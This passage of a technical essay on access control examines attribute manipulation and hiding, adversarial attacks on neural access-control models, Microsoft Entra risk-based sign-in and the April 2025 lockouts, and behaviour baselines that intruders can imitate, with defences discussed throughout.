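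The same shortage of real data affects most later work. In an updated survey of research to the end of 2024, Nobi and colleagues describe the field as "still in its infancy" and complain that the few public datasets leave out relevant information. *Structure-Aware Transformers for Hierarchical Authorization in Personal AI Agents* (2026) uses a network to predict which of 171 permissions a person would give to an AI agent. The users in the experiments are simulated and grant about 15 permissions each, so a model that refused every permission would be right 91% of the time. *Agentic-ZTA* (2026) goes further by having agents built on language models make access decisions.

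Nobi and colleagues suggest running the network alongside ordinary rules rather than replacing existing access control straight away. They propose following the rules when the two disagree and using the disagreements for further training. The network could also work in the background and flag permissions that look wrong, which would make its errors much less harmful.

*ZT-DAC* (2026), a system for energy networks, puts a rule engine in front of its learned model. The model can refuse a request that the rules allow, but it can't override a refusal by the rules. This prevents the model from wrongly granting a request that the rules refuse, but every legitimate request has to pass both tests.

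Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati tested a smaller safeguard, a list of prohibitions that they had checked against the full policy. Under the document-management policy, their learned model alone granted 41% of the requests that the list prohibits. Adding the list blocked all of them without making the system refuse any more legitimate requests. But the list covered only 4.2% of all possible requests and did not affect the model's false grants among the rest.

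## Gaining access by changing attributes

The error rates in these experiments apply to requesters who don't change the recorded attributes. Someone whose request is denied may be able to change those attributes and ask again. This is a problem for written rules as well as neural networks, because even a correct rule gives the wrong answer if the requester controls a value it tests.

### Rules that test an editable field

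Microsoft's directory service Entra ID, formerly called Azure Active Directory, holds the accounts of an organisation's staff and guests. Administrators can create dynamic groups, which automatically include every account whose attributes satisfy a rule. Those accounts get any permissions the group has.

The security company mnemonic describes how this can go wrong. A company has outsourced the management of its virtual machines to a contractor called Bluefish, whose staff all have "bluefish" in their login names. It therefore writes this rule:

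```
member of "machine managers" if
    requester.login_name contains "bluefish"
```

Ordinary users can't change their own login names to match the rule, but by default they could invite guests, whose login names are based on their email addresses. Anyone can register an address containing "bluefish" with a free email provider. In mnemonic's test, a guest with such an address joined the group and received permission to manage the machines. The researcher had seen groups with rules about login names in earlier work, but doesn't report any real break-in through one.

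Stopping ordinary users from inviting guests would block this particular route. According to mnemonic, the underlying mistake is basing membership on a value that an attacker can choose. The company could instead use an employer code that only its personnel office can enter.

Microsoft advises administrators to check who can edit an attribute, both in Entra ID and in any older directory that supplies its value, before they use it in a group rule. A helpdesk worker who can edit the department field in an older directory may be able to grant cloud permissions, even though nobody decided to give them that power.

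The value may even come from another organisation. Microsoft (2023) warned about applications that use the email address in a user's sign-in data to decide what the user may do. An administrator can give an account without a mailbox any email address, including one belonging to somebody at another company. An application that serves both companies may then mistake the account for that person's. Microsoft advises against ever using this address for authorisation, because it can change and may not be unique.

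Requesters can also change the attributes of the resource. In Google Cloud, administrators can attach tags to resources and write conditions that test them. Suppose developers may manage any database with the tag environment = test. A developer who can also attach tags could attach that tag to the production database and then manage it too. Mitiga, a cloud security company, found that seemingly low-risk roles for viewing resources and attaching tags can be enough to gain further permissions. It calls this misconfigured trust rather than a bug. Administrators can fix it by restricting the right to attach a tag as tightly as the access the tag allows.

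Reused tag names can cause the same problem as reused usernames. Google Cloud's *Tags and conditional access* recommends writing conditions with permanent IDs, but administrators then have to update those conditions whenever they delete and recreate a tag.

Sometimes a rule admits the wrong requester even though nobody has edited anything. Some AI agents now have their own user accounts in Entra ID. *Microsoft Entra agent users can join your dynamic groups* (2026) describes a test in which a rule for all member users also matched an agent's account, so the agent could inherit whatever access the group has. Adding a condition to the rule excludes agents, but one way of writing that condition silently matches nobody, and an administrator who used it would remove all the people from the group too.

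### Leaving an attribute out

Suppose an accounting firm lets auditors read a bank's files unless they also work for a rival bank. Requesters prove their attributes with digital certificates from the organisations they work for. An auditor who works for a rival can present only her professional certificate and withhold the one from the rival. If the system treats the missing attribute as "no rival", she can read the files.

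Griesmayer and Morisset (2013), in *Automated Certification of Authorisation Policy Resistance*, call this an attribute hiding attack. The hospital's seal rule accidentally failed in a similar way when a record had no "sealed" attribute. Hiding an attribute is easiest in open systems, where requesters supply some of the information. The hospital's decision point fetches attributes from the hospital's own databases, so to hide one, a member of staff would have to delete a value or make the database unavailable.

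A policy is monotonic if removing information from a request never leads to a better decision for the requester, as *Towards A Generic Formal Framework for Access Control Systems* (2012) defines it. For grants, this means:

```
if the system grants a request with some attributes missing,
it would also grant the same request with all of them present
```

The accounting firm's policy isn't monotonic, because the system grants the auditor's partial request and would refuse the full one. *PTaCL* (2011), which presents a policy language for open systems, proves that policies built in certain ways are monotonic. The evaluation returns a set of decisions, since a missing value can leave more than one possible. The system must then grant access only if the set contains nothing but "permit".

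| The auditor | Missing means "no rival" | Only "permit" opens the file |
|---|---|---|
| Reveals her work for a rival | refuse | refuse |
| Hides her work for a rival | grant | refuse |
| Has no rival client but can't prove it | grant | refuse |
| Has no rival client and can prove it | grant | grant |

The third row shows the drawback of this approach. An honest auditor has to prove that she doesn't have a rival client, so someone trustworthy has to issue complete client lists. The proof also requires that no individual test in the policy becomes true because a value is missing. A test such as "no client on record" doesn't meet this requirement, because hiding a client makes it true.

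Griesmayer and Morisset built a tool that looks for weaknesses of this kind. It first searches for a request that would gain from hiding an attribute and then for a proof that no such request exists. They demonstrated it on two simple policies.

### Many small influences

If a rule requires the requester to be a nurse, a clerk can't satisfy it by changing other attributes. A neural network may have no such requirement. It combines many influences, so a few small changes can outweigh a large one.

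This example uses the simplified network from the previous section, which adds up weights and grants a request if the total is above 0. Hana, the clerk in geriatrics, wants to read the cardiology handover file. The weights below are invented.

| Fact | Current value | Weight | Altered value | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profession | clerk | −1.0 | nurse | 0.8 |
| Ward | geriatrics | 0.1 | cardiology | 0.6 |
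| Office | annexe | −0.2 | main building | 0.3 |
| Mailing list | none | −0.1 | cardiology news | 0.4 |
| Course taken | none | −0.1 | record keeping | 0.3 |

Hana's total is −1.3, a probability of 0.21, so the network denies her request. The personnel office controls her profession and ward, but she can edit the other three fields herself. If she changes all three, her total rises to 0.1 and her probability to 0.52, and the network grants the request although she is still on record as a clerk in geriatrics. Changing only one or two of them wouldn't be enough, so an administrator who reviewed the fields one at a time could reasonably conclude that each was harmless.

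However, Hana has to find the right combination of values. For the Bluefish rule, one value was enough, and anyone who could read the rule knew which one.

Hiding an attribute can also help a user gain access when a network makes the decision, as Nobi and colleagues warn in their survey. With one-hot encoding, a missing profession might become a row of zeros, which would remove the −1.0 from Hana's total and leave −0.3. She would then only have to change her office to gain access. When Nobi and colleagues proposed replacing the rules with a network, they left open whether it could handle requests with deleted attributes.

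### The 2022 experiment

Nobi, Krishnan and Sandhu (2022) measured how often such changes succeed, in *Adversarial Attacks in Machine Learning Based Access Control*. They attacked networks that controlled access in two simulated systems. The attack tries to reach a grant while changing the inputs as little as possible, which in simplified form means minimising

```
cost = distance between the network's output and a grant
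       + λ × size of the changes
```

The number λ determines how heavily the attack penalizes large changes. An attacker who knows the network's weights can calculate how a slight change in each input would affect the output. They can then move the inputs a little in the direction that lowers the cost function, and repeat until the network grants the request. More than 95% of the attacks succeeded on one system and more than 98% on the other.

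This version of the attack treats every fact as equally easy to change, which is unrealistic. The researchers therefore added a penalty for changing attributes that are hard to alter:

```
size of the changes = sum over all facts of
                      (change in the fact × difficulty of altering it)
```

In Hana's case, if every field has a difficulty of 1, the easiest attack is to falsify her profession, which alone raises her total to 0.5. If her profession and ward have a difficulty of 10 and the other fields have a difficulty of 1, the easiest attack is to change the three fields she controls, for a total difficulty of 3. This helps explain why the penalty made the attacks less successful without stopping most of them. With the penalty, the average success rates were 75% and 79%.

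Protection in a real organisation may work better or worse than in the simulation. It could work better because a locked personnel record prevents a change, whereas the simulated penalty only discourages it. But the researchers based the protection on correlations in the data, which is not how real organisations decide who can edit a field. Hana's office might be closely associated with the right to read certain files, even if any employee can update the office field.

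The attacker's knowledge of the network is another generous assumption. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) makes similar assumptions in examining an attack on a model that detects suspicious access to hospital records. The attacker is a nurse or doctor with full access to the model and some knowledge of the logs. Staff could plausibly learn part of the logs from their own patients and from watching colleagues. They would be much less likely to have the model's weights, unless they helped run the system or stole a copy.

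Keeping the weights secret doesn't solve the problem, though. Balogun, GhasemiGol and colleagues (2026), in *Toward secure and practical machine learning-based access control*, tested black-box attacks, in which the attacker doesn't know how the model works inside. They also included the structural constraints and dependencies between attributes found in traditional ABAC, which the earlier models lacked. They tried five types of deep-learning model on synthetic and real-world data and found vulnerabilities across them. These findings make it harder to attribute the 2022 result to the attacker's inside knowledge, although the study was not an exact replication of that experiment.

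A black-box attacker who learns by trial and error risks being noticed in a live system, because each attempt requires changing an attribute and making a request, and both may be logged. The attacker can still try to hide among ordinary requests by imitating someone's usual behaviour.

### Could the altered records exist?

An attack on an access-control network can succeed in theory with an input that no real database could contain. With one-hot encoding, a series of small changes can produce an input that is 0.6 nurse and 0.4 clerk. The network will calculate an output for it even though nobody has that profession. Rounding to the nearest profession gives a real value, but the network may then refuse the request again. A record can also be impossible even if each of its values is valid, for example if it combines the profession of nurse with a job grade that only porters can have.

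The success rates of 95% and 98% therefore show how easily the networks' outputs changed. To measure success against a real system, they would have to include only records that somebody could actually enter. This is hard to check in a simulation, which has no personnel office to determine which combinations of attributes are possible.

Some evidence suggests that realistic changes can work. In the earlier test by Nobi and colleagues, replacing the two most influential facts turned about a third of refusals into grants, without any search for the best changes. Research on other models whose inputs must obey fixed relationships also suggests that attackers can adapt. TechTalks' *The challenges of adversarial machine learning in constrained-feature applications* (2022) describes two attacks designed for such models. One includes the constraints in the function it minimises, where the mathematics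 allows it, and corrects the remaining violations afterwards. The other uses a genetic algorithm, a search method loosely modelled on evolution, to balance fooling the model, keeping the changes small and obeying the constraints. Attacks that ignored the constraints failed, but those that took them into account succeeded far more often. A high success rate may therefore exaggerate the danger if the altered records are impossible, and a low rate may only mean that the researchers used the wrong attack.

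### Protecting the inputs and the decision

The obvious defence is to take influential attributes only from protected sources. Protecting one necessary attribute may be enough for a rule, but with a network the organisation has to consider the combined influence of all the attributes that requesters can still edit. Hana, for example, needed to raise her total by more than 1.3, and her three editable fields could together add 1.4.

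In a deep network the influences interact, so they can't be added up, but an organisation can run the network on every combination of values that a requester could choose. With five offices, ten mailing lists and four courses, Hana would have 200 combinations. At the speed Chhetri and colleagues measured on their small computer, checking these would take about 0.4 seconds, and checking one sensitive file for 4,500 users would take about 27 minutes. This test uses only values that exist, and if it finds no grant, changing those fields can't get anyone into the file. However, one more editable field with 20 possible values would make the test take 20 times as long.

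An organisation can also leave editable facts out of the model. In a synthetic test, Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati excluded six forgeable attributes from every model they compared. However, some of these facts may be useful for judging honest requesters, so the model may make more ordinary mistakes without them.

Signing an attribute protects its value on the way from the source to the decision point. If the personnel office signed "Hana is a clerk", the system would detect any change from "clerk" to "nurse". But a signature wouldn't have helped with the Bluefish rule, because the guest's email address was genuine. A signature also doesn't stop someone from withholding a certificate. They could present an old one too, unless it has an expiry date or the system checks whether it is still valid.

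To protect the network itself, Nobi and colleagues suggest adversarial training, which adds altered examples to the training data. In their survey, they call it one of the most successful defences, although most of the attacks they cover concern computer vision. A slightly altered picture of a cat still shows a cat, so its correct label is clear. In access control, a small change may justify a different decision, for instance when a clerk really does move to cardiology. If another clerk's true record is identical to Hana's altered one, the network can't deny her access without also denying him access.

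A stricter threshold is less reliable against an attacker than its measured error rate suggests. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati achieved a 1% false grant rate, but the guarantee behind it assumes that new requests resemble the ones used to set the threshold. An attacker who alters records to gain access breaks this assumption.

Fixed rules that the model cannot override give a stronger guarantee. If the attributes they check are correct, they block every request they cover, even if an attacker fully controls the model.

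This guarantee also depends on the inputs. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati tested it on a synthetic policy they wrote. When they removed attributes, the prohibitions failed to match 60% of the requests they should have blocked. The ordinary model still refused most of these, so the system granted only 2.8% of the requests that the prohibitions were meant to stop. With a model that approved every request, as a compromised one might, the system granted all 60%. They conclude that missing attributes are a greater danger to such a system than an attack on the model.

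The prohibitions could refuse access when values are missing, as the safe version of the hospital's seal rule does, but faulty data could then shut out people with a right to access. In another of the researchers' tests, damaged attributes triggered prohibitions by mistake. The system granted none of the prohibited requests, but it blocked 44% of the requests that no prohibition was supposed to cover.

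## Microsoft's risk-based sign-in and the lockouts of April 2025

An intruder who signs in with a stolen password gets the victim's attributes, but may be signing in from a device or place the victim has never used. Microsoft's directory service, Entra ID, uses learned models to turn such differences into a risk level, which a written rule can then test.

### From a score to an attribute

Simons and Puertas Calvo (2019), in *Presenting the new Unfamiliar Sign-in Properties*, describe how this works. A model compares each sign-in with the user's past behaviour and calculates the probability that someone else is using the account. The system then converts this risk score into one of four levels: high, medium, low or no detected risk. The component that does this, ID Protection, sends the level to Entra's rule engine, Conditional Access. In the hospital example, ID Protection would be another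 policy information point, like the ward rota. Two typical rules, in the notation used earlier, are:

```
sign-in rule:  require step-up check if
                   request.sign_in_risk in {medium, high}

account rule:  require password change if
                   requester.user_risk = high
```

An administrator can write these rules without understanding the model. But Microsoft describes the levels in words, such as "a reasonable chance" for medium, and doesn't say which probabilities they correspond to. If Microsoft retrains the model, an unedited rule may start interrupting different people.

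Microsoft doesn't publish its formula either, but Wiefling, Jørgensen and colleagues (2022), in *Pump Up Password Security!*, tested a published one that Google, Amazon and LinkedIn probably use in some form:

```
risk score = product over all features of
                 (share of everyone's sign-ins with this value)
                 / (share of this user's sign-ins with this value)
             × (share of attacks aimed at this user)
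             / (share of all sign-ins made by this user)
```

The last two lines are the same for every sign-in by one user at a given time, so only the product matters when comparing them. With invented figures for two features:

| Sign-in | Network | Browser | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual network, usual browser | 0.10 / 0.80 | 0.30 / 0.90 | 0.04 |
| Usual network, rarely used browser | 0.10 / 0.80 | 0.20 / 0.01 | 2.5 |
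| Rarely used network, rarely used browser | 0.05 / 0.005 | 0.20 / 0.01 | 200 |

The third sign-in is 4,800 times as suspicious as the first. In the second, the familiar network offsets much of the suspicion raised by the unfamiliar browser. The same effect helps an intruder who imitates the user's habits. A value the user has never had before would make the formula divide by zero, so a working system has to give it a small probability.

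Wiefling and colleagues also tried more complex learned models, but the average user had only about four recorded values per feature. With so little data, most of these models rated almost every sign-in as risky unless all the values were the same as before.

Risk-adaptable access control is an older and more ambitious idea. *Risk Adaptable Access Control (RAdAC)* (2009), by McGraw of the US National Security Agency, describes a system that would estimate the risk of granting a request in real time and weigh it against the operational need for access. Troops under heavy fire, for example, might receive classified information despite a high risk of a leak, if the policy allowed need to override risk. Entra's rules consider risk but not how badly someone needs access, so a doctor in an emergency and a clerk making a routine request get the same treatment at the same risk level.

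### What Entra looks for

When someone signs in, their browser or app receives a token, a digital pass that it can present later instead of asking for the password again. A thief who copies the token may need neither the password nor the victim's phone. Entra therefore looks for suspicious tokens as well as suspicious sign-ins. Microsoft lists dozens of detections, including these four:

| Detection | What triggers it | When Entra calculates it |
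|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar sign-in properties | A device, browser, location or network that is new for this user | During the sign-in |
| Atypical travel | Sign-ins from two distant places, given the time between them and the user's past locations | Afterwards |
| Anomalous token | A token with an unusual lifetime, or one used from an unfamiliar place | During or afterwards |
| Leaked credentials | The user's current password in a collection of stolen passwords | Afterwards |

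The first two detections have to learn what is normal for a user. The unfamiliar properties detection is off while it learns, which takes at least five days, so it can't catch someone who takes over a new account during that time. Atypical travel first learns for 14 days or 10 sign-ins, whichever comes first. It ignores places that colleagues regularly use, but people who travel a lot still have more opportunities to trigger it. Microsoft says the anomalous-token detection used to be deliberately noisy and still has a higher than normal chance of false alarms at the low and medium risk levels.

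The leaked-credentials detection works differently, because it compares stolen passwords with the ones users have now. Microsoft always rates a match as high risk.

Sign-in risk concerns a single request, while user risk concerns the account. Suppose an accountant signs in from a borrowed laptop and Entra rates the sign-in as medium risk. She confirms it on her phone, which resolves the sign-in risk. A week later, Microsoft finds her password in a collection of stolen passwords and raises her user risk to high. The account rule applies to her next sign-in, even from her own desk at her usual time. According to Microsoft, medium and high user risk last until someone resolves or dismisses them, while low risk expires after six months.

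Detections that run after a sign-in can take up to 48 hours to appear in an administrator's reports, so an intruder may have finished by then. But these detections can use more information than a model that has to produce a result during the sign-in. The later model can also clear a sign-in that the faster one flagged.

### Asking for proof or blocking the account

A rule that applies can require a step-up check, require a password change or block access. Microsoft's *Configure and enable risk policies* recommends a step-up check for medium or high sign-in risk. For high user risk, it recommends a newer option called risk remediation, which selects the response based on how the user signs in. Users with passwords must complete a step-up check and then change their password, while those who sign in without one lose their existing sessions and must sign in again.

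Microsoft also warns against putting both kinds of risk into one rule. A combined rule would not apply to an account with a leaked password whenever the sign-in itself looked normal.

A step-up check alone may not stop an attacker with a stolen token, because the token can carry a record that the real user already passed such a check. Microsoft recommends also requiring a fresh sign-in.

Governments have given stricter advice than Microsoft. The US cybersecurity agency CISA requires federal civilian agencies to block high-risk users and sign-ins, and a high-risk user stays blocked until an administrator deals with the account. *USR*, a template from the Australian Signals Directorate, also blocks high-risk users but exempts a group of accounts. Microsoft prefers to let users resolve the risk themselves, because blocking sometimes stops legitimate users from working.

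Blocking is safer against a thief who has both the password and the victim's unlocked phone, since that thief could pass the check and choose a new password. This may justify the federal rule for agencies that foreign intelligence services target. For most companies, Microsoft's approach seems better, because a user can clear a false alarm in a few minutes instead of waiting for the helpdesk.

Many organisations may not choose either approach. Marcussen (2026) reports in *MC1507808* that Microsoft created a remediation rule for high-risk users in the directories of customers with its premium licence. The rule was due to switch on in the week of 28 October 2026 unless customers had turned it on or off themselves. Microsoft had retired an older kind of risk rule on 1 October, and Marcussen thinks many customers had no rule about user risk in the meantime and hadn't noticed.

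### How much the checks help

The best evidence from Microsoft's own customers concerns the step-up check. Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023), in *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, studied business accounts with suspicious activity between April and September 2022. The system automatically demanded a second proof of identity from accounts that had one set up. Specialists reviewed a sample of sessions by hand, and the researchers used the results to estimate how many accounts attackers had taken over in the whole population:

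```
without a second proof:   1.0071% of accounts
with a second proof:      0.0079% of accounts
reduction in risk:        1 − 0.0079 / 1.0071 = 99.22%
```

Customers who set up a second proof may also be more careful in other ways, which would exaggerate its effect. A second test in the study partly avoids this problem. Among 128,000 accounts with leaked passwords, the researchers found 7,861 that had a second proof and had definitely been attacked with the leaked password. The second proof stopped 98.56% of these attacks. Codes sent by text message failed in 1.66% of cases, and notifications in Microsoft's phone app failed in 0.97%.

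These are impressive results, but they don't show how accurate the risk score is. Simons and Puertas Calvo reported that the 2019 changes improved detection of compromised sign-ins by over 100% and cut the false positive rate by 30%. Without the starting values, those figures could describe a good detector or a poor one. One customer commented that the new detection was still creating "a lot of noise" after two months, including alerts about the company's own network addresses. In *Identity under attack*, a blog post from October 2026, Microsoft promises investigations up to 90% faster but gives no detection or false alarm rates.

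Wiefling and colleagues provide better evidence about scoring, from a different company. They analysed 31.3 million real sign-in attempts by 3.3 million users of an online service owned by the Norwegian telecoms company Telenor, and modelled the attackers. Legitimate users rarely had to give more proof of identity, even when the researchers set their formula to block more than 99% of attackers who had the password and imitated some of the user's circumstances. The number of extra checks users faced depended significantly on how often they signed in.

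### Ninety attacks and a thousand false alarms

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a company has one million sign-ins, of which 100 are attacks. If its detector catches 90% of the attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of the legitimate sign-ins, it will flag 90 attacks and about 1,000 legitimate sign-ins.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
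| Hostile | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Legitimate | about 1,000 | about 998,900 | 999,900 |

Of about 1,090 alarms, 90 are true, so the precision is about 8%, even though the detector makes the right decision 99.9% of the time. For half the alarms to be true, the detector would have to flag 0.009% of legitimate sign-ins instead of 0.1%.

Whether the false alarms are acceptable depends on the rule. If wrongly flagged users each spend 30 seconds confirming the sign-in on a phone, they lose about eight hours of work in total. If the rule blocks each of them for an hour, they lose 1,000 hours.

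The step-up check also stops most of the flagged attackers. At Meyer and colleagues' success rate of 98.56%, about one of the 90 would get in, along with the ten that the detector missed. Requiring the check at every sign-in would let in only one or two attackers, but it would interrupt 999,900 legitimate sign-ins instead of 1,000. Microsoft also warns that constant requests can tire users and increase the chance of a phishing attack, presumably because people get used to approving them.

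The share of alarms that are false also depends on the number of attacks. If 10,000 of the million sign-ins were hostile, the same detector would produce 9,000 true alarms and 990 false ones, a precision of 90%. An administrator who had learned to ignore alarms when attacks were rare would now miss thousands of real ones.

### The weekend of 19 April 2025

On 18 April 2025, Microsoft found that it had been storing some users' refresh tokens in an internal log that should have contained only metadata about them. An app uses a refresh token to renew its access without asking the user to sign in again. Microsoft corrected the logging and invalidated the tokens to protect customers, but this accidentally generated alerts that the users' credentials might have leaked. *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (Office 365 IT Pros, 2025) reproduces the statement by Microsoft's support staff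 on which this account is based.

An administrator whose own account was blocked wrote the article. According to the organisation's log, an unfamiliar Microsoft application called MACE Credential Revocation appeared in its directory just after 05:00 UTC on Saturday 19 April. At 05:01 the application changed the date from which the account's refresh tokens were valid, which forced a new sign-in. Entra now listed the account as at risk because of leaked credentials, and Microsoft's chat program Teams could no longer sign in.

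The same thing happened at many other organisations, as Apostol (2025) reported in *Microsoft Entra Lockouts Spark Concern Over New Security Feature Rollout*. Some administrators found that the blocked accounts had little in common. TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* (2025) quotes one who saw no risky sign-ins or other detections, only a sudden rise in risk "from zero to high". Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts* (2025) adds that people who signed in without passwords lost access too, which made a password leak an unlikely explanation.

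Many administrators first blamed the new application for the lockouts. On the following Monday, Ulrich (2025) described it on a security podcast as a new feature for flagging compromised accounts. In its statement, Microsoft attributed the lockouts to the token invalidation and didn't mention the application. Both explanations could be partly right. The log shows that the application reset the tokens' start date, so Microsoft may have used it to invalidate them.

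The dates don't match either. Microsoft said it sent the alerts between 04:00 and 09:00 UTC on Sunday 20 April. The administrator's log records the event at 05:01 on Saturday, and BleepingComputer's *Microsoft Entra account lockouts caused by user token logging mishap* (2025) also reports that the lockouts began on Saturday morning. Since the logged time falls within Microsoft's stated hours but a day earlier, Microsoft probably gave the wrong date.

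During the lockouts, Microsoft's service status page showed no problem with Entra, and one administrator was told of a regional outage that nobody had reported. Customers therefore had to decide for themselves whether the alerts were real. A writer for Office 365 IT Pros suspected a false alarm but reset the password anyway, which restored access. Administrators could also mark users as safe. Microsoft later confirmed to the press that it had generated the alerts by mistake and promised affected customers a review of the incident.

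### When the errors arrive together

Microsoft attributes the lockouts to a faulty procedure rather than an error by a learned model, so a more accurate model would not have prevented them. The alerts reported leaked credentials, a detection that doesn't normally involve prediction. Microsoft describes a match as verified exposure and "not a heuristic or probabilistic signal".

The rules also worked as administrators had intended, blocking accounts with high user risk, but the risk attribute was wrong. Hu and colleagues' distinction between the source of a value and its accuracy applies here, because the inaccurate risk level did come from Microsoft. Customers had good reason to trust this detection more than the others, and so to let it block people automatically.

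The thousand false alarms in the earlier calculation are spread over a million sign-ins, so a helpdesk can deal with them one at a time. A faulty shared signal produces errors at once. If it locked a third of a company's 900 accounts on one morning, 300 people would need help, possibly including the administrators who could unlock the others. An average false alarm rate doesn't distinguish between these cases, even though the second can stop a company from working.

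False alerts can also affect organisations whose own accounts are fine. Entra evaluates a guest's risk in the guest's home organisation, and the host's administrators can't reset the guest's password. Microsoft gives the example of a technician who manages other companies' systems. If the technician's credentials leak, those companies' rules may block the technician too. A false alert at one service provider could therefore leave several of its customers without support.

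When a leaked password is the only suspicious signal, a step-up check is a better response than waiting for a second, independent signal before blocking the account, because a thief who has the password usually lacks the second proof that the check requires. Waiting would have kept the locked-out users working in the case TechRadar reports, since the administrator it quotes saw no other suspicious signal. But when a password really has leaked, there may be no second signal until the thief uses it.

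### Preventing mass lockouts

Microsoft recommends exempting emergency accounts from these rules, so that someone can still get in and fix the problem if all the administrators are locked out, even by a wrong risk signal. But the rules also wouldn't stop a thief who obtained one of these accounts, so an organisation has to protect them in other ways, for example by keeping a security key in a safe and setting an alert for whenever anyone uses the account.

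Administrators can also test a rule in report-only mode, in which Entra records what the rule would have done without enforcing it. *Managed Policies* (2026), which tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, shows that in August 2026 Microsoft cut the minimum trial for the rules it creates itself from 45 days to 30, and the notice before enforcement from 28 days to 14. A trial can reveal that a rule would interrupt too many people in a normal month. It would have revealed the April problem only if it had included that weekend, because the signal changed while the rules stayed the same.

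Releasing the change itself in stages would have been more useful. If Microsoft had first invalidated the tokens of a few hundred users and checked their risk levels an hour later, it might have noticed the false alerts before they spread. However, leaving the other exposed tokens valid for longer would have given anyone who had copied them more time to use them. Microsoft could also have tested the procedure on its own test accounts, with no risk to customers.

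Another safeguard is a limit on how many accounts a rule may block at once, which Microsoft's recommended settings don't include. For example, a company with 900 accounts might normally have one or two high-risk users a week. It could let the rule block up to ten accounts an hour, then require step-up checks for any others and alert an administrator. The checks are needed because a thief with hundreds of stolen passwords would also exceed the limit, and the system shouldn't let thieves into the remaining accounts without a check. Microsoft could apply a similar limit to its alerts across all customers, where a sudden jump would be easier to see.

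Self-service recovery reduces the harm when these measures fail. If an administrator needs five minutes to check and unlock each of 300 accounts, the work takes 25 hours, while users who can prove their identity can all recover at the same time. Users who haven't set up a second proof of identity before a false alert have to wait for an administrator, because Microsoft prevents users it has flagged as risky from registering one. Otherwise, a thief could register their own phone.

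Microsoft's newer remediation option would also have helped the people locked out in April who had no password to change, since they would only have had to sign in again. It doesn't cover AI agents, but Microsoft has a preview rule that blocks any agent with a high risk level. An agent can't confirm its identity on a phone, so a person has to investigate, and a false alert could stop many of a company's agents at once.

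## Behaviour baselines that can be imitated or shifted

Hana had to edit three fields in her record to fool the network. A system that judges people by their behaviour is easier to influence in one respect, because whatever they do becomes part of the record. It compares each request with a behaviour baseline, a model of what is usual for that requester. An intruder can study what is usual and imitate it, and a malicious employee can gradually change what counts as usual.

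AWS and Microsoft both sell products that compare activity in Amazon's cloud with such baselines. AWS reports requests that its model flags as anomalous, for example because of who made them or where they came from. Microsoft scores activity in its security product Sentinel, but advises customers to use the scores to prioritise investigations and not as the only trigger for an alert. Blocking people automatically based on a score requires much more confidence in it.

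### A risk score for every request

Pandey, Singh and Pathak (2026), in *Explainable Adaptive Zero Trust Framework for AWS with Adversarial Robustness Evaluation*, describe a system that does block people automatically. It keeps checking requests throughout a session in Amazon's cloud, using eight signals with different weights:

| Signal | Weight |
|---|---|
| Network address with a poor reputation | 0.22 |
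| Unusual time | 0.18 |
| Unusually many requests per hour | 0.17 |
| Unknown or untrusted device | 0.14 |
| Repeated failed sign-ins | 0.12 |
| Unusually long session | 0.08 |
| Sensitive resource | 0.05 |
| Unusual country | 0.04 |

Each signal has a value from 0 (normal) to 1 (highly suspicious). A learned model adds an anomaly score, also from 0 to 1, for how much the event as a whole differs from the others. On a scale of 100, the formula is:

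```
risk score = 100 × (sum of weight × value over the eight signals
                    + 0.08 × anomaly score)
```

Below 50, the session continues. From 50 up to 80, the requester has to pass a step-up check, and at 80 or above the system restricts the session. This takes about ten seconds, mostly because Amazon's log arrives late, so an intruder's first few requests go through.

The system detected 91.0% of 1,275 simulated attacks. It did best against attackers who slowed down their requests to avoid attention (96.0%) and worst against those who imitated the real user (83.9%). The imitators watched their victim for 72 hours and then copied the victim's working hours, request rate and order of work. The system missed 45 of the 280 imitation attacks, and all 45 occurred in the first seven days of a user's baseline.

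Pandey and colleagues blame the short history, but the weights suggest a more lasting problem. In the missed attacks, the network address, country and time looked normal, and the request rate was only slightly raised. If all four signals are at 0, the others can't add up to 50 even at their maximum:

```
100 × (0.14 + 0.12 + 0.08 + 0.05 + 0.08) = 47
```

An intruder could then open the most sensitive files from an unknown device, after repeated failed sign-ins, without facing a step-up check. A year of behaviour history would prevent this no better than a week's, unless the longer history made the victim's habits harder to copy.

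Even the imitators who were noticed would mostly have faced only a step-up check, since their average score was 63.4. That check may stop a thief who has a stolen key but not the victim's phone. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* discusses a similar attack on hospital record auditing, in which staff disguise improper access as ordinary work.

### Labels made from the score

The 91.0% is weak evidence about real attackers. A program generated all 8,500 records in the study, and Pandey and colleagues labelled them safe, medium risk or high risk using ranges of the same risk score they were testing.

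Because the labels are based on the score, the evaluation can't detect the score's worst mistakes. If an honest employee does something unusual and scores 85, she is labelled "high risk", and a system that locks her out is counted as correct. If an intruder scores 20, he is labelled "safe", and letting him continue is also counted as correct. The study also describes the high-risk records as its simulated attacks, which is hard to reconcile with score-based labels because the imitators' average score falls in the middle range.

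Another weakness of the test is that its detection rates apparently include attacks from the data used to build and tune the system. Pandey and colleagues say they set aside 20% of the records for testing, which would include about 255 attacks, but the rates cover all 1,275.

In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) combined behaviour baselines with other detectors and allowed at most ten false alarms a day. The combinations performed far worse on a real log than in a simulation. In a simulated company, the best combination found 81% of the attacks that left traces in several systems. On 58 days of sign-in logs from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which include known activity by a team of test attackers, the combinations found any of that activity only once.

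The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the laboratory's data came from a single kind of log, while the simulation recorded everything. But the simulated employees were also too similar to each other, which makes unusual behaviour much easier to notice. On a scale of inequality where 0 means that everyone is equally active, they scored 0.05, against 0.25 to 0.70 in the data Canale compared them with.

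### Accounts without a history

Commercial products also have gaps in detection while they build their baselines. Sentinel typically needs 7 to 14 days of steady data from Amazon's cloud before its baselines are ready. Entra's detection of unfamiliar sign-ins is off while it learns a new user's habits, and Microsoft notes that a user can return to this learning period after a long absence. A thief who takes over the account of someone on parental leave may therefore escape this detection, though others still apply. If an intruder is already using an account while the system builds its baseline, the intruder's habits become part of that baseline.

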